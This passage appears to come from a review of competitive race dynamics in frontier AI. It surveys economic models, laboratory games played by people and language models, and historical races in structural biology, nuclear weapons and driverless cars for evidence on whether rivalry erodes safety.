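Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between racing and a rule that binds everyone. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. In the main calibration, the benefit of delay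 outweighs the added exposure.

A firm that considers one more month of delay weighs the reduction in hazard against what the month costs it. With N firms, a racing firm accepts the delay only if slowing the whole industry by a month would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a firm's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three firms, Gan's numbers give 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule the threshold is r alone, 0.25 percent. Two things account for the difference. One firm's delay removes only its own share of the industry's hazard, and it costs the firm some of its chance at the prize. When all firms slow together, nobody's chance changes.

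| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One firm slows to 0.06%, two respond | 35% (the two others) | About 20 months (the two others) | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

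Restraint by one firm reduces risk by only 27 percent as much as the same restraint applied to every firm. The full common rule is nearly a halt. Firms still reach the end of the takeoff period in 69 months, but only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount.

The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and describes them as judgments. The three firms come from the same example. Gan also assumes that racing firms use half their computing power for capability research and that the prize makes up half the industry's value, and then sets κ so that firms choose that share of computing power. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how fast developers race, only how much slower development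 would be under a common rule if they race that fast.

Gan's results depend a good deal on the assumed disaster probability. When Gan lowers it from 75 to 25 percent, the common rule still brings it down to about 4 percent, but the formula gives a takeoff period of roughly 48 months instead of 69. The share of the excess risk explained by competition for the prize also falls, from 65 to 44 percent when averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. At such levels no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would push firms past the 50 percent share.

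Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Gan concludes that audits alone do not slow the race, because every firm can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still make the race less dangerous. In the model, if every firm had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the probability of disaster would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though firms would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent. Adding a common rule would lower the probability to 4 percent.

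This conclusion is limited in scope because Gan's firms choose a constant research share and cannot react to what an audit reveals. The model therefore excludes the benefit that Fudenberg and Koh expect from evaluators, which is that each firm could see that its rival is keeping pace. That benefit would also require evaluators to share their findings, and Gan notes that the accord does not oblige anyone to publish audit results.

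### Where the models contradict each other

The models differ most on whether knowing more about rivals helps. Armstrong and colleagues found that it often makes a race more dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect depends on how much luck decides the winner. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, earlier knowledge of a rival's progress makes pacing easier. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news of a stop helps at most levels of trust but can hurt when trust is in the middle range.

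Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the firms learn and how they can respond. In the one-choice models, a team learns how capable its rival is and can respond only by choosing its own safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns whether its rival is holding back and can reward restraint or punish a breach. In practice, the same disclosure often reveals both capability and restraint. A published test score can show that a developer has kept to an agreed pace, but also that the gap between it and a rival is nearly closed.

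In Gan's model, firms slow to the pace of the common rule if each publishes its capability findings immediately, because no firm can then get ahead. In practice, firms publish late and leave things out, which restores part of the incentive to race.

The models also disagree about how far rivals follow one firm's restraint. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival may follow completely if it sees the restraint and the hazard is high enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a credible commitment by one firm can slow the others. In Gan's model, rivals follow only partly when one firm nearly halts, and may speed up when it slows slightly. Their response to a slight slowdown depends on the ratio of the prize to the value that each surviving firm keeps whether or not it wins. With N firms, rivals slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. A single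 rival therefore always slows down, but with five firms the prize must be more than 15 times what each firm keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller than that, one firm's restraint leaves the others in a closer contest, in which each month of head start matters more.

### Predictions to check against the record

Most of the models support the following predictions, but each has exceptions.

1. A smaller lead means less safety. This comes from Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the opposite result when enmity is high. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, firms can be exactly level and still careful.

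2. More developers mean less safety. Han and colleagues, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all find this, and Armstrong and colleagues do in most cases. Polborn finds the reverse when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. In one version of Gan's model, each firm can become more careful as others join while the total risk still rises.

3. More enmity means less safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this result directly. The nearest equivalent in Fudenberg and Koh's models is β, the rate at which a rival's progress eats into a firm's profit, and it works the other way. A higher β makes a race costlier for both firms, so with a constant hazard they can sustain pacing at lower levels of danger.

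4. Those behind take more risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with private information, the weakest teams take the least care. A follower that hurries while the leader waits also fits the pacing rule, however, so speed alone does not show that a follower is racing.

5. Developers copy a rival's care or carelessness. Han and colleagues build copying into one of their strategies, and it loses to unsafe play in a short race unless the risk of disaster is high. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, copying follows from self-interest when the hazard is high enough and firms can see what their rivals do. Gan expects rivals to follow only partly.

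6. Restraint appears when the perceived hazard is high and stopping is visible. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models support this. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, a worse catastrophe deters nobody. *Racing to Ruin* adds two exceptions of its own: a high hazard restrains firms less if it persists after they stop, and quicker news of a stop can backfire when trust is moderate.

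## Experiments with people and language models playing a race

A few researchers have turned race models into laboratory games for volunteers and, more recently, for language models. These experiments are useful because researchers can set the rewards and watch every choice, and because we can't tell from a company's records what it would have done without its rivals.

### A race for two players

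For Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers recruited online each played a company in a technology race against a randomly chosen stranger. The game closely follows the theoretical race of safe and unsafe rounds by Han and colleagues. In each round both players choose at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player also earns a small sum that depends on both choices:

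| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it ends with probability 20 percent, which makes nine rounds the expected length. The player with more steps then wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner may suffer a "setback" that wipes out everything it earned in the game, with probability

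maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk. Losers faced no risk and kept their earnings from the rounds, however often they chose Unsafe.

Here is a sample game with invented choices, the payoffs above and a maximum risk of 60 percent:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A earns | B earns | Total steps, A and B |
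|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5 and 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 and 6 |

If the game ends here, A wins the prize and has 108.4 units. A chose Unsafe in three of five rounds, so the risk of losing everything is 36 percent, and A's position is worth 69.4 units on average. B keeps 6.6 units for certain. If A had chosen Safe in round 5, the two would have tied with 57 units each, and A's risk would have been 24 percent, for an average of 43.3 units. The last unsafe choice raised A's average by about 26 units, although A could not know that the game was about to end. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, it would have raised A's average from 36.5 to 49.9 units. The prize is so large compared with the round earnings that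 a lead of half a step can justify a big risk.

### What the payoffs reward

Fernández Domingos and Han analyse the game with four simple strategies. A player can be always safe, be always unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last choice, or start unsafe and then copy. Their formulas give these average earnings in units for a player who meets a rival with a fixed habit:

| Player's strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
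|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Start safe, then copy | 59 | 17 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more by playing unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent.

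The difference between 60 and 90 percent matters most against an unsafe rival. Racing is the better strategy at 60 percent, but at 90 percent a player does better by starting safe and then copying the rival. The player then stays half a step behind, collects the earnings from each round and never faces a setback.

Always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once at the start and then copies the rival stays half a step ahead to the end. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player wins the prize at a 10 percent risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulate a population that closely imitates successful strategies, unsafe play is nearly universal at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent and nearly disappears at 90 percent.

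### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play.

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and the gamble they chose had no detectable relation to how they played the race. A change in the payoffs that should have reversed the best strategy made no visible difference.

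Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10 percent risk group, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for sex, age, nationality and appetite for risk. The adjustment matters because the researchers ran each risk level on different dates and drew a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent risk group and 23 percent of the 60 percent risk group.

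The four-strategy model fits these results only if imitation is very noisy. At the best-fitting setting, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 units more switches to it only 62 percent of the time. With that much noise, the model predicts a gentle slope instead of a sharp change, so the fit is weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

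The results people quote from this experiment come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. Such patterns are worth testing again, but they are weaker evidence than a prediction that came true. The regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Copying is the clearer of the two patterns. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the main regression, when a player has just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next are about 1.8 times as high if the rival has just chosen Unsafe. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the ratio is only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. That regression gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, so it leaves out any lasting influence the two players had on each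 other early in the game.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its effect depends on what the two players did in the round before. From the coefficients of the fullest regression one can work out how being one step ahead, rather than level, changes the odds of choosing Unsafe:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds for a player one step ahead |
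|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

After two safe choices, leaders were more careful and followers took more risk, which matches the paper's title. This result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the regression controls for each player's first choice (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without that control). After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and players chose Unsafe more often than Safe. In a simpler regression that averages over all four situations, leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often than followers, but the difference was not significant.

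Part of this arises because unsafe players move faster and so tend to become leaders. Comparing leaders with followers therefore mixes the effect of position with the habits that put players there. The experiment gives some support to the prediction that developers copy a rival's carelessness, but little to the prediction that those behind take more risk.

### No game without a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum risk but not the competition. Every participant had one rival and played for the same prize, and nobody could earn it just by reaching a fixed number of steps. The experiment therefore cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices. The unsafe option also earned more in every round, and some participants may have chosen it for that reason alone. The researchers' recommendation to reduce competitive pressure may be sound, but it goes beyond their data. A fairer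 test would give some players the same choices and rewards without a rival, then compare their choices with those of players who had one.

The risk in the game was also private, so a careless winner lost its own money but did not harm the other player. In models of catastrophe, such as those by Armstrong and colleagues or Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster hurts everyone, including competitors who took care. A player in the experiment who thought the rival was reckless could stay safe by falling back. Falling back does not give that protection when the danger is shared, and theoretical predictions differ on whether people would then hold back or race harder.

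These volunteers had two minutes for each decision, could not talk to their opponent and could earn at most £5 in bonuses across the whole session. A company's directors can take legal advice, negotiate and consider their company's reputation, and they face the same few competitors for years. The copying is the result most likely to carry over to companies, since it appeared even between strangers who would never meet again. The 56 percent rate of unsafe play is not an estimate of how often a board would cut safety.

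### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game and compared them with the human participants (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Their main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including several of the companies' smaller and cheaper ones. Each model played against a copy of itself.

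| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of later unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in steps |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last choice |
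| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

The models played very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. Gemini-3-Flash chose it 100 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 percent at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose it 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices followed no clear rule, whereas people responded mainly to their rival.

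Most of the models also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues looked for similar sequences of play in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns, which covered 87 percent of the human and model players. People used all eleven, but every game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games followed one of three. In contrast, 52 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's games followed none of the eleven. A simulated race with several copies of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5-nano would therefore leave out most of the variety in how people play.

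Describing the company's executive in the instructions as more willing to take risks also had a large effect. Depending on the model, the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. Among people, measured appetite for risk had made no difference.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The main seven may do better, but nobody has shown that their choices reflect an understanding of the payoffs.

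The study also includes 180 races among three, four or five companies, all played by GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither row rises steadily with the number of companies. Even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. If every company chooses Safe, each earns 0.33 units per round in a group of three but loses 0.2 in a group of five. The races are therefore a poor test of whether more developers mean less safety.

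In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 20 percent of the time as leader and 33 percent in last place. When the researchers described its executive as a bold risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time as leader and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that, as in the human data, leaders chose Unsafe more often because choosing Unsafe had put them in the lead.

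Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. The findings hardly apply to a company's board unless it hands such decisions to a language model, in which case the wording of the instructions could matter more than the rival.

### Patent races and tournaments

Economists have run race experiments for much longer, usually about patents. In a patent race, companies invest in research and the first to finish gets the exclusive right to the invention. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested a well-known theory of such races and found only limited support for it. Players who were level invested more as they neared the finish, as the theory predicts. But leaders did not invest more than followers close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

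Kassab and Xie (2025) found in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* that players made the most effort when they were level, less when they were ahead, and the least when they were behind. Those who started behind were also less likely to win.

On this evidence, falling behind can lead people to ease off, whereas race models predict that they will hurry. The games differ in what a player who is behind can do. Investment costs money in a patent race, so a follower with poor chances can save by giving up. In the game by Fernández Domingos and Han, the faster option also pays more in each round, and there is no reason to drop out. A frontier developer that falls behind can either spend less on the race or look for ways to speed up that cost no money, such as shorter tests. Patent-race experiments help explain the decision about spending, but they did not let players choose how much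 care to take.

Tournament experiments test the choice of risk more directly. In *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010), two contestants chose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. Nieken and Sliwka predicted that the choice would depend on the size of any lead and on whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed and fail together. Participants mostly behaved as predicted.

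The second condition matters because the follower gains no ground if both contestants gamble and their gambles always have the same result. A leader can then protect its position by copying the follower's gamble. If the results are independent, the follower may win while the leader fails. Race models seldom include this condition, yet it could matter for AI. Developers that use similar methods may find that the same shortcut works for all of them or for none, which would make it less useful for catching up. A board's willingness to take a risk would then depend on what its rivals are trying as well as how far ahead they are.

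### A role-play with governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced an early version and proposed role-play as a way to explore plausible futures and educate people who work on AI policy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totalled almost 200 hours of play.

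Four teams usually play, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep either decision secret. The facilitator running the game then decides what happens.

In the games, the companies generally end up racing each other. Company teams stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority in their own decisions. The teams tend to form an American and a Chinese bloc, steal each other's models and research, and reach the most advanced AI at about the same time. The bloc that expects to lose often uses military force to stop the other from deploying that AI. Agreements to slow down are difficult to reach, and deception is common. Cooperation usually requires a government to step in, for example by nationalising a company. Games that end well almost always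 involve coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

The facilitators strongly influenced these outcomes. The paper draws on the experience of three of them, who helped design the game and wrote the paper with one colleague who had not run games. During play, they decided whether players' actions succeeded and how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, both openly and without meaning to. The facilitators also grew more concerned about an AI race as they ran more games, which may have affected their later rulings.

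The design of Intelligence Rising also favours a race, because the game starts from conditions that resemble one and gives each team its own way to win. Many players already had an interest in AI risk, and all five conference games took place within the effective altruism community, where worry about advanced AI is common. There were no comparison games in which the teams had no reason to race, so the frequency of racing in the game is not evidence of how often real companies race.

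In other respects, this exercise is the most like a real boardroom. Small groups argue over a decision, bargain with governments and can hide what they are doing, and AI companies arranged four of the games for their own staff. The exercise is therefore a good source of possibilities to look for in the record, such as a company that promises officials safety while cutting it internally.

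## Evidence from older races in weapons, science and driverless cars

The laboratory games lasted minutes and were played for small sums. Scientists, governments and car companies have raced for much larger rewards, and outsiders have since studied their data, archives and accident reports. These fuller records give a better chance of finding out whether having a rival made people less careful.

### Scientists racing to publish

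The best quantitative evidence comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, scientists usually grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them and build a model that fits the data. Spending more time on the crystals or the model can improve the result, but another laboratory may publish the protein's shape first.

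Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) models this as a scientist's choice of how long to keep working without seeing a rival's progress. The more likely a rival is, the sooner the scientist publishes and the worse the result. Important proteins attract more scientists, so the model predicts that the most important work will also be the most rushed. This can happen even when the winner doesn't get the whole reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that losing such a race made a team only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners received more attention.

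Hill and Stein tested the prediction on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the structure in its first three years. They based this estimate only on facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.

They measure speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the day the scientist deposited the structure, which excludes the work of growing crystals. Their quality measure combines three technical scores: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientist had set aside, and what share of the angles in the protein's backbone are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores.

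Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 10 percent of the high-potential proteins and about 6 percent of the low-potential ones were in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited the same protein when the winner's structure came out. Ordinary laboratories finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, but the quality was two-thirds of a standard deviation lower, roughly the distance from the median to the 25th percentile.

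Adjusting for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to solve, removes only about a tenth of the gap in quality. About three quarters of the gap remains in comparisons between projects led by the same scientist, though the difference in speed is then no longer statistically significant.

A better check comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as many different protein shapes as possible. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear that a rival will publish first. Hill and Stein's estimates imply these differences between a high-potential and a low-potential protein:

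| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

If important proteins are harder to solve, quality should fall in both columns. Hill and Stein therefore attribute only the difference between the columns, about four months and 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. This assumes that importance and difficulty are equally correlated in both groups. That is uncertain because the structural-genomics groups had larger teams and worked on simpler proteins. Those groups may also have felt some rivalry, in which case competition accounts for more than 0.4 standard deviations.

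The structural-genomics groups were also much faster, taking 0.6 years on average compared with 1.7 for other groups, partly because they seldom wrote a paper about the structure. Someone comparing only average speeds would have wrongly concluded that they were the ones racing. Comparing testing times at AI companies could mislead in the same way if one company's tests include more paperwork than another's.

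Structures that really were in a race took about five months less but were almost the same quality as others, which fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists responding to the rivals they fear while working, whereas the archive records only rivals who turned up. To get around this, they compare human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. This method finds that competition lowers quality, but it assumes that human proteins differ in quality for no other reason, which Hill and Stein concede is hard to prove. The comparison with structural-genomics groups is therefore the stronger evidence.

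Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

Frontier AI resembles structural biology in its secrecy, the advantage of being first and the time that careful work takes. But it has no public archive that scores every developer's safety work by the same method, and no obvious equivalent of the structural-genomics groups, which also produce protein structures but have less interest in being first. A carelessly released model could also do irreversible damage, whereas a poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time until someone corrects it.

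Structural biologists once limited such races themselves. Scientists would announce that they had crystallised a protein, and others usually left them alone to solve it. As the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, this norm became too hard to enforce, and scientists now keep their projects secret. Race models predict that restraint is easier when competitors can see what the others are doing and harder when there are many of them, and this history fits both predictions. However, the field became larger and more secretive over the same period, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

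### Racing against a misjudged rival

Hill and Stein also tested the effect of merely believing that a rival exists. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and the rest that probably nobody was. Those who imagined a rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Their score for planned precautions, based on six steps such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code, was only 3.4 percent lower than the others' score. A larger survey across other sciences gave broadly similar results.

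Scientists may also overestimate how much competition they face. They put the chance of a rival at 72 percent when the imagined project was good enough for a top journal, and at 57 percent when it would suit only a mid-ranking one. In the archive, 8 percent of ordinary laboratories' structures were in a race. The gap is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because the archive misses rivals who gave up early.

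Governments have misjudged their rivals with far more at stake. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb drove the early American effort. In 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists carried on with a small reactor programme. The Allies found firm evidence of this only in November 1944, when the American intelligence mission Alsos seized a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

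Work on the American bomb continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter. Almost nobody followed him. Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity and others because they hoped to shorten the war with Japan. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb that July.

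The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead over the United States in long-range missiles, based on mistaken estimates. After the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, partly because of satellite photographs, the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the number that year at four. The United States was already ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

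Most race models leave out errors of this kind. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information, a leader at full enmity with a true lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20 percent chance of disaster. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, so better information would make this particular race safer.

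In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm stops when it learns that its rival has stopped, if the danger is great enough. In both historical cases, however, the programme continued after news that the rival was less of a threat than feared, because by then it had other purposes and supporters. The builders of the atomic bomb, for example, finished it even after learning that their rival had never really started.

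Neither case is good evidence about care, since the governments mainly changed how much they built and how fast. Some of the carelessness at Los Alamos clearly had nothing to do with Germany. After Japan announced its surrender, two physicists there received fatal doses of radiation in experiments with the same plutonium core, one in August 1945 and the other in May 1946.

AI developers know more about each other than the Allies knew about Germany, because they regularly release products that anyone can test. They know much less about each other's unreleased models, so a rumour may be enough to prompt a response, as when OpenAI began its mathematics experiment after hearing that Anthropic had already succeeded. The same problem affects American beliefs about China. AI companies, like the bomb project, have reasons to continue that don't depend on any one rival, so learning that a competitor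 is far behind might not slow them much.

### Two driverless car accidents

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's driverless car division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was competing with Waymo, Google's sister company, and others to develop driverless cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's data and company records.

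The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid stopping for false alarms, so the car did not brake hard. The human operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

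Several precautions were missing:

- Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems.
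- Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Managers seldom checked video of the operators, although they had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy in the preceding year.
- In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It told investigators that this allowed it to put more test cars on the road and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person.

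The last of these comes closest to the trade-off between speed and safety in the race models. Uber could test more cars with the same staff by giving up the second observer in each car. But a company without rivals might also want to test more cars, and Uber did not mention a competitor in its explanation.

The official findings do not name one either. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, on an organisation that "did not make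 safety the top priority".

These findings are strong evidence that Uber took too little care, but they don't show why. Competition can shape a company's culture, so an investigation that stops at culture can't show whether competition played a part. Uber's conduct after the crash suggests that it could have taken precautions despite the competition. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then resumed with two operators per car on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, while its competitors were still developing their cars.

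Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that competed with Waymo in San Francisco, failed in a different way. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to Cruise's account of a later review, staff played or tried to play the full video of the crash, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and staff did not mention the dragging to them.

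Cruise and General Motors had commissioned that review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm found no intent to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Passages quoted by software engineer Dan Luu describe leaders as "fixated" on correcting media reports that the robotaxi had caused the accident. They were protecting Cruise's reputation, which matters more when customers and regulators can turn to a competitor, but the published findings do not link the leaders' behavior to competition.

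A company's own law firm is a weaker source than the NTSB, and lawyers reviewing how Cruise handled regulators had little reason to ask whether it had expanded too fast. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. In a settlement with federal prosecutors in November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the accident. The admission concerns what Cruise concealed, and it also does not identify a rival as the reason.

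Like driverless car companies, frontier AI developers test a new technology under few binding rules and largely judge for themselves when it is safe enough. But a car crash has an identifiable victim, a precise time and a detailed data record, while harm from an AI model may be spread over many people or hard to trace to the model. The United States also has no agency that investigates AI accidents with the routine access to company records that the NTSB has. If the driverless car investigations could not link a company's safety lapses to pressure from a rival, outsiders will find it even harder to do so with AI companies.

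### Why airlines stayed safe

Airlines competed harder after deregulation in 1978, but Rose found that flying continued to get safer. Three conditions help to explain this. First, an airline cannot hide a crash, and investigators publish the causes so that other airlines can learn from them. Second, an airline that has a crash must compensate victims and may lose passengers. Third, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and can ground a fleet, so no airline can gain an advantage by dropping below the minimum standard.

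Uber's tests in Tempe lacked the last of these. The NTSB found that federal regulators had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving and invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but did not require or approve them. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. After the crash, Uber hired an aviation safety specialist and began to set up a safety management system, a formal method of controlling risk used in aviation.

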